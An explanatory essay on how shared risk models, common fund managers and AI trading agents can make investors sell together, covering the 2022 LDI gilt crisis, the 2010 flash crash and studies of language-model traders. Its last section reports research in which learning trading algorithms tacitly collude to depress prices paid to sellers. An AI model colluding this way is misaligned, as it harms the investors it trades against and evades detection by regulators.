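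Suppose a pension fund puts £20 million into an LDI fund, which borrows £40 million and buys £60 million of gilts. The LDI fund's leverage is 3. If long-term rates rise by one percentage point and the gilts lose 20% of their value, the LDI fund has £48 million of gilts and £40 million of debt. That leaves £8 million of its own money, so its leverage has doubled to 6. To bring it back to 3, the pension fund has to supply £8 million in cash, or the LDI fund has to sell £24 million of gilts, half its holdings.

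The pension promises have also become cheaper to meet. If they were worth £100 million and had the same sensitivity, they are now worth £80 million. The pension fund is better off overall, but it can't use this gain to pay a lender at short notice.

The trigger came on 23 September, when the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts. Yields on 30-year gilts, which rise when gilt prices fall, rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days. LDI funds all needed cash at once, and many sold gilts to get it, which pushed yields higher and brought further demands for collateral. The Bank of England later told Parliament that the four-day rise was more than twice as large as any since 2000. A model based on prices from those years would have made the funds' cash reserves look safer than they were.

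Pooled LDI funds, which combined the money of many smaller pension funds, were under the greatest pressure. A large pension fund with its own LDI portfolio could often find more cash within days, but the manager of a pooled fund had to ask dozens of boards of trustees for it, some of which met only every few months. Pooled funds held only about 10% to 15% of the money in LDI, but the Bank feared that their failure would leave banks holding large amounts of gilts as collateral and trying to sell them.

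The trustees could have kept more cash in reserve, and their regulators could have required it. In the end, the Bank of England stopped the selling. On 28 September it offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 trading days, a maximum of £65 billion. It later raised the daily limit and included inflation-linked gilts, but had bought only £19.3 billion of gilts when it stopped on 14 October. It had sold them all by January 2023.

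Politicians and economists have argued about how much of the rise in yields was due to the tax plans and how much to LDI. Yields fell by about a percentage point on the day the Bank stepped in, before the government had changed its plans, which suggests that forced selling played a large part. But yields climbed again in October and fell back once a new chancellor had dropped most of the tax cuts, so worries about the government's finances also mattered. Researchers at the Bank later estimated that forced sales caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

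The hedge worked as intended, since the gilts and the pension promises fell in value together. The trouble came mainly from shared positions in one part of the bond market, shared leverage, and a common rule that losses had to be covered in cash within days. The risk model mattered relatively little, because a pension fund with a completely different one would have received the same demand for cash if it had owned the same gilts with the same borrowing.

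In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that the Pensions Regulator be given the remit to consider financial stability alongside its other duties. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) still listed this recommendation as outstanding in November 2026.

Investors could get into similar trouble in the sterling corporate bond market. A later Bank exercise asked financial firms how they would respond to a severe shock. MNI's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* reports that pension funds and other fund managers planned to sell sterling corporate bonds before government bonds. This plan is sensible for one fund, but the corporate bond market is much smaller and could run out of buyers if all the funds followed it.

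### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then regained most of their losses, all in little more than half an hour. American regulators traced much of the plunge to a program that a mutual fund company used to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised trading volume, so the program sold even faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

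The danger in the 2010 flash crash came more from speed than from shared risk models. One large order was enough to start it, and the fastest traders reacted to each other's orders without needing a common estimate of risk. The worst was over before anyone could have called a meeting, whereas the sales in the four other episodes took place over days or weeks, long enough for managers, lenders and central banks to meet about them.

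### AI shares and French bonds in autumn 2026

The shares of AI companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections of November 2026, as investors reconsidered how large, fast and expensive the industry's investments would be. According to the Bank of England, some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling assets to reduce their borrowing. The Bank of England (2026) had warned in July that concentrated, correlated positions and growing leverage made a sudden fall in share prices more likely.

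Hedge funds also appear to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The Bank bases this on market intelligence, and says political and fiscal uncertainty in France contributed too. It says hedge funds in many government bond markets are fairly heavily leveraged and follow similar strategies in different countries. The effects on other markets were limited in both cases, and trading in British gilts remained orderly.

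The Bank is more specific about the mechanism in South Korea, where leveraged exchange-traded funds worsened recent falls in share prices. These funds promise a fixed multiple of the market's daily return. With $100 million of investors' money, a fund that promises double the return holds $200 million of shares. If shares fall 10%, its holdings are worth $180 million and its investors' money shrinks to $80 million, so it has to sell $20 million of shares to get back to a multiple of two. Every such fund has to sell on the same day, and each can calculate how much to sell without a risk model.

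The cause of the selling in AI shares and French bonds is not known. The Bank's account doesn't identify the hedge funds or say how much they sold, and it doesn't mention shared risk models or platforms. Some funds may have reached VaR limits that they calculated with similar software. They may also have faced demands from lenders or withdrawals by clients, or decided that AI companies were overpriced. To tell these reasons apart, an investigator would need the funds' records of when they breached a limit, received a demand for collateral or changed their minds.

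## What the data show about shared managers and platforms

No published study appears to follow Aladdin's clients and test whether the platform makes them more alike. The closest evidence is about shared asset managers, because American insurers have to name their managers and report every bond they own. It shows that sharing a manager makes insurers more alike, but there is much less evidence on whether they will sell together in a crisis.

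### How to measure the overlap

*Asset Manager Commonality and Portfolio Similarity* (Ozdagli and Ryfe, 2025) examines the corporate bonds that American life insurers held from 2006 to 2020. Ozdagli and Ryfe calculated each issuer's share of each insurer's bond portfolio, then compared insurers in pairs using cosine similarity. This measure is 0 if two portfolios have no issuer in common and 1 if they hold the same issuers in the same proportions.

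Suppose insurer A has half its money in a carmaker's bonds and half in a bank's. Insurer B has half in the same carmaker and half in a phone company. To compare them, multiply their weights issuer by issuer and add up the results, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, since only the carmaker appears in both. Then divide by the "length" of each portfolio, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Here both lengths are √0.5, or 0.707:

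similarity = 0.25 / (0.707 × 0.707) = 0.5

If B swaps half of its phone company bonds for the bank's, the similarity rises to 0.87.

The average pair of life insurers had a portfolio similarity score of only 0.156. If two insurers each spread their money evenly over 100 issuers, that score would mean they had about 16 issuers in common.

### Insurers that share a manager

Pairs with a manager in common scored 0.096 higher than other pairs. But insurers that already want similar bonds may well hire the same manager. Ozdagli and Ryfe therefore compared each pair's scores in years when the two insurers shared a manager with its scores in years when they didn't, after allowing for trends that affected everyone. The difference shrank to 0.034, so nearly two thirds of the original gap came from lasting features of the insurers. The remaining difference was almost as large as the effect of belonging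 to the same insurance group.

| Measure | Average pair | Increase with a shared manager | Increase relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of holdings | 0.156 | 0.034 | 22% |
| Similarity of yearly changes in holdings | 0.030 | 0.017 | 57% |
| Part due to raising the same issuers' weights | 0.035 | 0.013 | 36% |
| Part due to cutting the same issuers' weights | 0.028 | 0.007 | 25% |
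| Correlation of returns | 0.84 | 0.012 | 1.4% |

(The two parts add up to more than the total because opposite changes count against it.)

An insurer might still change its strategy first and then hire a manager to carry it out. Ozdagli and Ryfe therefore looked at managers that shut down, because a closure has little to do with any one client's plans. When a closure reduced the overlap between two insurers' lists of managers, the insurers' portfolios became less similar, by about as much as the main results predict. This estimate is less precise than the main results because closures are rare.

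The effect also grows slowly, doubling after about ten years with the same manager. The insurers' new trades, as well as their holdings, became more alike only gradually, so the time it takes to replace bonds doesn't fully explain the slow growth. Ozdagli and Ryfe think managers gain influence as clients come to trust them. If an insurer had hired a manager to carry out a ready-made strategy, its trades should have changed almost at once.

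From 2016 insurers also had to report whether outside managers ran more than half of their assets. Sharing a manager that mainly gave advice raised similarity by about 0.017, and the effect was roughly twice as large when the manager ran most of both insurers' assets. Advice therefore makes insurers more similar even when the client makes the final decision. Two insurers that both handed over most of their assets also became about 0.012 more similar even if they used different managers. Those managers might have used similar models, followed the same indices or preferred the same bonds.

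### Why the Dallas researchers are not alarmed

Regulators worry more about insurers selling the same bonds than about insurers buying them, but sharing a manager had a larger effect on purchases than on sales. An issuer's weight in an insurer's portfolio can fall without a sale if the insurer buys other bonds. When Ozdagli and Ryfe counted only cases where the insurer had reduced its holding, the results hardly changed.

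Sharing a manager made returns only very slightly more similar. Ozdagli and Ryfe removed the part of each bond's return that a government bond with the same sensitivity to interest rates would have earned. The average pair's remaining returns still had a correlation of 0.84, and sharing a manager added just 0.012. In the three-issuer example, suppose the bonds are equally volatile and the returns of any two have a correlation of 0.8. B's swap raises the similarity of the portfolios from 0.5 to 0.87, but the correlation of their returns only rises from 0.94 to 0.99. Corporate bonds mostly rise and fall together, so an insurer's choice of bonds has little effect on how closely its returns match another insurer's.

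*With few firms advising life insurers, is financial stability at risk?*, a summary for general readers by Ozdagli, Ryfe and Han, concludes that the threat to financial stability is relatively small. That is reasonable for the average year but less reassuring about a crisis. The effect on shared sales is smaller than the effect on shared purchases, but it is still a quarter of the average. The study also pools year-end holdings over 15 years, so it can't show whether clients of the same manager sold in the same bad week.

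*Portfolio Similarity and Asset Liquidation in the Insurance Industry* (Girardi, Hanley and colleagues, 2020) uses insurers' holdings and dated trades from 2002 to 2014. It finds that insurers with more similar portfolios sold more of the same assets over the following year. The link was strongest for riskier assets. Insurers with similar holdings of safe assets that matched their obligations to policyholders made fewer sales in common.

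They also studied insurers after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, when many property insurers had to sell assets to pay claims, and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, which hurt insurers that held a lot of bank debt. Both times, exposed insurers with more similar portfolios sold more of the same assets, and the prices of the corporate bonds they shared fell further. There is good evidence that a shared manager makes portfolios more similar and that similar portfolios lead to more common selling under stress, but neither study tested the two steps together.

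### Advice is not software

Ozdagli and Ryfe distinguish managers who invest an insurer's money from managers who mainly advise, but they don't distinguish either group from firms that only supply software. On the regulators' form, insurers list advisers and brokers with authority to invest for them, so an insurer that rents Aladdin and makes its own investment decisions would have no reason to list BlackRock.

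This could bias any conclusion about platforms in either direction. BlackRock is one of the five managers that insurers use most, and it runs its clients' money on Aladdin, so part of the shared-manager effect could come from the platform. But two insurers that rent Aladdin and have different managers would count as sharing nothing. If the software makes them alike, the comparison group is already more similar than it should be, and the study misses the software's effect.

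### Large fund companies and the 2009 merger

A large fund company can also act more like one investor than a collection of separate funds. In *The Granular Nature of Large Institutional Investors*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2016) examined American stocks from 1980 to 2016, when the ten largest institutions' share of the market rose from 5.6% to 26.5%. They call such institutions "granular" because shocks to their separate parts do not cancel out.

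Ben-David and colleagues found that money flowed into and out of mutual funds in the same family at more similar times than it did for unrelated funds. The correlation was only about 0.03 higher, but that made it about twice the average. Trades were also more alike within a family, even after the researchers removed trades a fund would make just to invest new money or pay out withdrawals. They suggest central research and common risk rules as possible reasons, but couldn't measure the contribution of either.

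Stocks were more volatile if the largest institutions owned more of them. By the end of the period, a one-standard-deviation increase in ownership by the top ten institutions was associated with an increase in volatility of about 16% of a standard deviation. In the market's worst 5% of quarters, stocks also did about 1.4 percentage points worse than similar stocks for every additional 7.3 percentage points of top-ten ownership. This gap disappeared in normal quarters.

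Much of this seems to come from the size of the trades. Large institutions moved prices more than small ones, but the difference disappeared when Ben-David and colleagues compared trades of the same size. They also found that the link with volatility was much stronger for index funds than for actively managed ones. Index funds don't pick shares with a risk model, so a shared model is unlikely to be the main explanation.

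BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors (BGI) in December 2009 gave researchers a natural experiment, because Barclays, the British bank that owned BGI, sold it to strengthen its finances after the crisis, not because of anything happening to the shares. BGI was the largest institutional owner of American shares and BlackRock was the twelfth largest, so the stocks BlackRock had owned before the merger now belonged to the largest investor in the market. Ben-David and colleagues found that the daily volatility of the stocks BlackRock had owned most heavily rose by 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points relative to other stocks, from an average of about 3.8%. They found no such effect when they repeated the test with made-up merger dates.

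Massa, Schumacher and Wang (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of BlackRock?*, studied how other investors reacted to the same merger. After BlackRock and BGI announced the deal, some funds began to avoid stocks that both companies held. These were mainly funds that held many of the same stocks and whose own investors could withdraw their money at any time. The jointly held stocks fell in price and became harder to trade.

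In an earlier version of their paper, Massa and colleagues also reported that volatility fell, the opposite of what Ben-David and colleagues found. Ben-David and colleagues compared stocks by how much BlackRock alone had owned, to capture the effect of BlackRock becoming part of a much larger firm. Massa and colleagues instead used the two companies' combined ownership, which better captures how other investors prepared for possible forced sales. If investors sell early because they fear a rush to sell later, a large owner can make a stock less crowded.

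Neither result isolates the effect of Aladdin, because the merger also changed the owner, the managers, the research and the size of the trades. BGI was also already using Aladdin for its American bond portfolios before the merger, according to WatersTechnology's *BGI Takes Blackrock's Aladdin for Fixed Income Portfolio Management*.

### Shared models and shared tests

Some professional investors blame risk software for crowding. In *Tech mergers have increased crowding risks, investors say*, Amit Deshpande of the asset manager T. Rowe Price recalls that there were about a dozen risk platforms when he started his career. The article suggests that mergers between suppliers since then may be one reason investors crowd into the same trades. This opinion is informed, but the effect of a shared model is less predictable than it implies.

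Many quantitative managers give their return forecasts and a risk model to an optimiser, a program that looks for the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and risk. Lee, Ruban and colleagues tested whether two such managers become more alike when they use the same risk model, in *Manager Crowding and Portfolio Construction* (2012). They worked for MSCI, which sells these models. They simulated portfolios of American shares from 2002 to 2010 instead of following real managers.

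In one case, both managers favoured shares that were cheap relative to earnings, a measure the risk model included as a factor. Each also used a different forecasting signal that the model didn't include. When they bought shares in proportion to their forecasts, their holdings had a correlation of 0.51. When they used an optimiser with MSCI's standard risk model, the correlation fell to 0.12. Under that model, the bet on cheap shares carried common risk and the private signals did not, so the optimiser put more weight on the signals, which differed between the managers.

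The other case reversed this. The managers bet on different factors in the model but shared a signal outside it, based on the part of a company's profits that hadn't yet arrived as cash. The correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.96 because the optimiser now gave more weight to the signal they shared.

Giving each manager a proprietary model made less difference than one might expect. The correlation was 0.24 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. But each proprietary model was MSCI's standard model with the manager's own signal added, so this wasn't a test of models that different people had built from scratch. The simulations do show that a shared model can make its users act more alike when they have all found the same gap in it.

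Regulators use stress tests to estimate how much large American banks would lose in a severe downturn. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that the tests led these banks to hold more similar portfolios. Banks cut back on the loans that lost the most in the tests, especially banks that had done badly in earlier tests. This was true even for loans with the same capital requirements, so the usual capital rules don't explain it.

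This is probably the best evidence that a common measure of risk can make institutions more alike. But a bank has to satisfy its regulator, whereas an Aladdin client can choose its own scenarios and limits. The result supports concern about shared risk measures that have consequences for the institutions using them more than concern about shared software.

### How to isolate Aladdin's effect

A simple comparison of Aladdin clients with other investors would prove little, because large bond investors with complicated portfolios have more reason to buy the platform and probably owned similar bonds already. Comparing clients before and after they joined would help, but investors can become more alike over the same years for other reasons. For example, average similarity among large American managers' share portfolios rose from 0.089 to 0.100 between the periods that *Artificial Intelligence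 and Systemic Risk* (2026) treats as before and after the spread of AI.

A better study would use the differences in when clients adopted Aladdin. Suppose the similarity of two insurers rises from 0.15 to 0.19 after both adopt it, while the similarity of otherwise comparable pairs that haven't adopted it rises from 0.15 to 0.17. The estimated effect is 0.02. Pairs in which only one insurer has adopted Aladdin are a useful check, because similarity should rise mainly when the second one adopts it.

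Researchers already have American insurers' holdings and trade dates, but they lack a full list of Aladdin clients showing when each joined and which parts of the platform it uses. Insurance regulators could get much of this information by adding a question about risk software to the form that already covers managers.

BlackRock states that Aladdin's calculations depend partly on what users enter, so clients' settings matter too. A researcher would need to know which clients use the standard risk models, what limits they have set and what happens when they exceed them. Clients that use only the accounting tools would make a good comparison group, since they use the same software but not its risk estimates.

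Even then, a firm might adopt Aladdin while also hiring new managers or changing its strategy. Revisions to the risk model would give a cleaner test, because clients don't choose their timing. A new correlation can push a fund over its VaR limit overnight, as it did in the two-asset example. If many clients received such a revision on the same day, a researcher could compare those it pushed over their limits with those still well below them. If only the first group sold over the next few days, the shared model would be the likely cause.

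The researcher would still need revisions large enough to matter, and those revisions might coincide with the market turmoil that prompted them. Comparing Aladdin's clients with other investors could also understate the effect, because investors who expect those clients to sell may sell first, much as some funds avoided BlackRock's stocks after the merger announcement.

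## Do AI agents make markets more alike?

A risk platform can give its clients a common estimate of risk, but people still decide what they think of a company and when to trade. An AI agent can take over those decisions, reading the news, forming a view, and choosing and placing the trade. Investors whose agents run on the same AI model could therefore share much more of their decision-making than two clients of Aladdin do.

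AI agents don't yet manage enough money for anyone to measure their effect on real markets. Most researchers have used mathematical models, simulated markets or laboratory experiments instead. Two studies use real market data, but neither can identify which trades an AI agent made.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

People usually worry about monoculture because a sudden shock could expose a weakness everyone shares. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can also do harm without such a shock, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

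In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates. Ann would be worth $100,000 to either firm, Ben $20,000 and Cal nothing. Everyone ranks Ben above Cal, but Ann's talent is easy to miss, and anyone who misses it ranks her last. A recruiter spots it 60% of the time and the algorithm 80% of the time. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

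| | If the other firm uses its recruiter | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | $52,000 | $48,000 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $64,000 | $50,000 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. So both use it, and both end up with $50,000 instead of the $52,000 they would have had if both had used their own recruiters. The algorithm misses Ann 20% of the time, and then neither firm hires her, while two recruiters working separately both miss her only 16% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

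Their theorem shows that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off together. It requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be worth more, on average, than the second name on the same list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm leaves the firms worse off. If this one spotted Ann 90% of the time, each firm would average $55,000 with it.

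Markets differ from this example in ways that could make the harm smaller or larger. Any number of funds can buy the same share, while only one firm can hire Ann. The hiring model also has no wages, whereas a share's price falls when investors overlook it, so someone who disagrees with the shared algorithm has more to gain. But a falling price can also force other investors to sell, and a bad hire at one firm doesn't force another firm to fire anyone. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a tool which helps each investor must help them all, but we can't use it to estimate how large the harm in a market would be.

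### More capable models, more similar trades

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models trade alike for reasons other than an asset's value. The researchers gave seven models from four companies the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model in each scenario.

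Two models both buying an underpriced share is no cause for concern. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how much each model usually bought or sold in response to a given gap between price and value, and subtracted that amount from its trades. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, for example, a model might usually buy 25 shares. If it buys 35, the extra 10 are what they call "non-corrective". A second model might usually buy 30 but this time buy 38, which is 8 extra. If the two models keep deviating in the same direction, their non-corrective trades are correlated.

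This correlation was higher for more capable pairs of models, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots. Because of the correlation, averaging any number of models could not cut the variance of the non-corrective part below about half that of a single model. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may find the same patterns in overlapping training data, or that developers all train them towards the answers people prefer, but they did not test either explanation.

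Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but apparently only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is far too few to rule out an effect. Ross and colleagues therefore probably go too far when they conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity. The link with capability is also less certain than 21 independent results would make it, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs. And "non-corrective" does not mean wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. Two good models may both give sensible weight to an analyst's opinion.

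They then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its underlying value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The larger the language models' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the underlying value. The models' similarity helped in this case because they were all correct about the value.

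The researchers next showed every model eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a model that relies on the comments values it at $92 to $96 and sells when it should buy. When language models were the only traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the models' trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were an ordinary mixture.

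The simulation is better evidence about the effects of misinformation than about the effects of model capability. Every agent read the same false comments, which would presumably have done less damage if only some agents had read them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, chose the right direction least often, but three models are too few to show a trend. Each simulated market contained only one kind of language model, so the results can't show whether a mixture would have done better.

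### Language models in a herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

One at a time, participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100, with a starting price of 50. Each has a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and the earlier trades. Before trading, participants say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Someone who would follow the majority in both cases is herding.

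In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always the most profitable choice. In the second, the market maker who sets the price believes there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed, and so adjusts the price slowly. Earlier trades then contain information that the price does not yet reflect, and herding is sometimes the most profitable choice.

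| Share of decisions | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Went against the majority, whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Did not trade, whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

(Most of the remaining decisions followed one signal and ignored the other. Hansen and Lee partly estimated how often people herded, because the original study reported this in a different form.)

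The model figures are averages across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models avoided herding largely because they ignored earlier trades, even when those trades were useful. In one round, four traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the slow price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it chose to sell if the signal was bad.

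That was a mistake, because the profitable choice was to buy after either signal. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.3, and each sale divides them by the same number. Three more purchases than sales put the odds at about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal cuts them to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth 83 on average.

The models did herd once Hansen and Lee's prompts told them when herding would be profitable. With those prompts, they herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51%, from 98.5% with the usual colours, and herding rose to 9%. All of that herding came from Llama 3, while Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards and Claude 3.7 was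 unaffected. Telling the models to act like professional traders, changing their pay or running the experiment for longer made almost no difference.

The result with guided models is the most relevant to real markets, because an investment firm would tune its agents for profit. Hansen and Lee simulated a longer market with such agents. The price usually reached the asset's value faster than with people, but in a few runs misleading early signals led the agents to copy one another, and the price stayed far from that value.

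These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee tested copying by giving each trader a separate signal with its own errors. Ross and colleagues gave every model the same information and tested whether the models reacted alike. A hundred agents could ignore one another and still all sell after reading the same headline. If agents copy each other less than people do, one cause of herding weakens, but the response to common signals remains.

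### Shared views and shared selling rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a market where AI agents manage the portfolios of ordinary savers. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set how similar their views are partly from measurements by Ross and colleagues. There are five AI providers, and the largest serves 80.5% of clients, the same as the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. The simulation uses price histories of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

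Each agent predicts which shares will do well. Many also have a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts positions when measured risk or losses pass a threshold. Half the agents reduce their shareholdings when measured volatility exceeds a target, and 30% sell half their shares once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

With so few providers, the clients' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. Kohli then measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The table shows how changes to the main version affected this drop.

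| Change | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | No clear change |
| Views tailored much more to each client | 6% larger |
| Different settings for each client's risk overlay | 52% smaller |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

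Varying the agents' views made little difference because most views only move money between shares. An agent that prefers a bank to a carmaker sells the carmaker's shares and buys the bank's, but a risk overlay sells both when it cuts risk. Agents with the same volatility target and the same volatility estimate therefore all try to sell on the same day, like the ten investors with the same VaR limit.

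The best remedy depended on the rule. When all the agents had volatility targets, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. Volatility is a signal that everyone sees, so trading slowly doesn't change it. When all the agents had rules based on losses, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34%. Varying the settings had no clear effect, because clients who own different amounts of shares already reach a 15% loss at different times.

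Kohli's finding about views partly reflects how the simulation works. The agents mostly compare one share with another and make small bets, but a real agent might conclude that its client should leave the stock market altogether. When Kohli gave every agent false, pessimistic information for five days, the market fell by about 1.2%, and the number of providers made almost no difference. A shared view can therefore cause market-wide selling if it is about the whole market.

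Provider concentration mattered most when only one provider was faulty. The same false information then pushed the market down by 1.05% if that provider served about 80% of clients, by 0.67% if it served 40%, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. The simulations only weakly support Kohli's further recommendation to use a variety of models to reduce crowding in individual shares. Even among agents with strong views, ten equal providers reduced the price distortions between shares by about 5%, while tailoring the views to each client reduced them by 15%.

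In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with all three remedies. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the low slightly less severe, because they sold early and started buying back before prices reached the bottom. The simulation covers only 20 shares and no bonds, and nobody knows how many real agents will have overlays like these. Still, the simulation suggests that investors with different AI models could sell together if their agents use the same risk estimates and settings, a danger that counting AI providers would not reveal.

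### Two studies with real market data

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, by Meng and Chen, combines a theory with a test on fund holdings. In the theory, investors who use AI make some of the same errors. When they all misjudge an asset, their trades move its price, and the new price affects what the asset is really worth. For example, a company whose shares have fallen may have to pay more to borrow. Developers then retrain the AI on the worse results, and investors sell again.

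Suppose each round of this feedback is 30% as large as the one before. An initial fall of 10% leads to another 3%, then 0.9% and so on, for a total of about 14.3%. If r is the strength of the feedback, the multiplier is:

1 / (1 − r)

The strength of the feedback, r, depends on how many investors use AI, how similar their errors are, how strongly prices affect real values, and how easily trades move prices. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. At r = 0.3, they would be 43% larger.

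In the model, the use of AI can also spread suddenly, because managers who fear being wrong alone feel more pressure to adopt it as others do. Going back is harder because their own skills fade. Suppose a manager's forecasts and the AI's both have an error score of 100. Once she starts relying on the AI, her own error grows by 10% a year, reaching 195 after seven years. Even if the AI's error then rises to 150, she is better off keeping it, although she would not have adopted an AI with that error at the start.

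Meng and Chen call this irreversibility, but they prove only that undoing the change takes better conditions than those that would have prevented it. In their simulation, the move into monoculture took about 8 years and the move out took more than 15. Unless their skills fade or they suffer some similar lasting loss, the model's investors go back as soon as the pressure on them eases.

The real data are quarterly reports of shareholdings from 10,957 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024. The small rise in similarity among large managers after 2016 is clear enough, and the average score jumped to 0.131 in mid-2020. The evidence linking this rise to AI is much weaker, because the reports don't record who used AI. Meng and Chen rely on indirect measures, such as the number of filings that mention "artificial intelligence", which rose from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year by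 2021. Many other things rose over those years, so a correlation with this count is weak evidence that AI made managers' holdings more alike.

A more careful test uses each manager's early investment in the 50 most widely held securities as a sign of openness to technology. But such a manager may just be following an index, and the growth of the largest companies would by itself make many portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen report checking for both explanations and still call their evidence suggestive.

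They also found that returns of managers who mentioned AI stayed about as close together in volatile quarters as in calm ones, while other managers' returns spread apart. This is consistent with shared errors, though index funds would show much the same pattern. The data can't test irreversibility, because mentions of AI kept growing. The paper's detailed figures for price movements within past crashes come from the model, not from market records.

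In Meng and Chen's theory, more similarity always means more risk. Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, argue that similarity can help or harm, depending on the state of the economy. In their model, algorithmic funds with similar errors can steady the flow of money to a healthy emerging economy. As the economy weakens, the funds' information about it becomes less reliable, and a smaller degree of similarity is enough to do harm. The same funds then pull out together, and local companies pay more to borrow and invest less.

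Toledo and colleagues studied money flowing into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. After changes in American monetary policy, herding by algorithmic funds made outflows larger, but only when the VIX, a measure of expected volatility in American shares, was high. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect. The result loses statistical significance if crises are defined by calendar year instead of by the VIX, and it weakens without the 2008–09 crisis. Most of the period came before language models, so the study is about algorithmic investing in general. The study found no amplification in calm periods, but this does not show that the funds steadied the market.

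If the effect depends on conditions, a test in a calm market could make AI agents look harmless. Kohli's simulation raises the same concern, because ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading algorithms can also act together without making the same mistakes. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated algorithms that learn from their own profits by trial and error. According to Toledo and colleagues, such algorithms can learn to collude without communicating and earn more than they would by competing.

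Suppose two algorithms detect every day that a share is too cheap. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each makes $5,000 a day. If both rush, each makes $3,000. If only one rushes, it makes $7,000 that day. But if the other then rushes every day in response, the first makes only $3,000 a day from then on. After three days it has made $13,000, instead of the $15,000 it would have made if both had kept buying slowly. Two algorithms that learn from such results may both settle on buying slowly, although nobody programmed them to cooperate. Investors who sell to them then get a worse price.

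Using different AI models wouldn't necessarily prevent the algorithms from coordinating, because they do so by reacting to each other's trades, which doesn't require the same training. The coordination would also be hard to prove, since there is no agreement to find.

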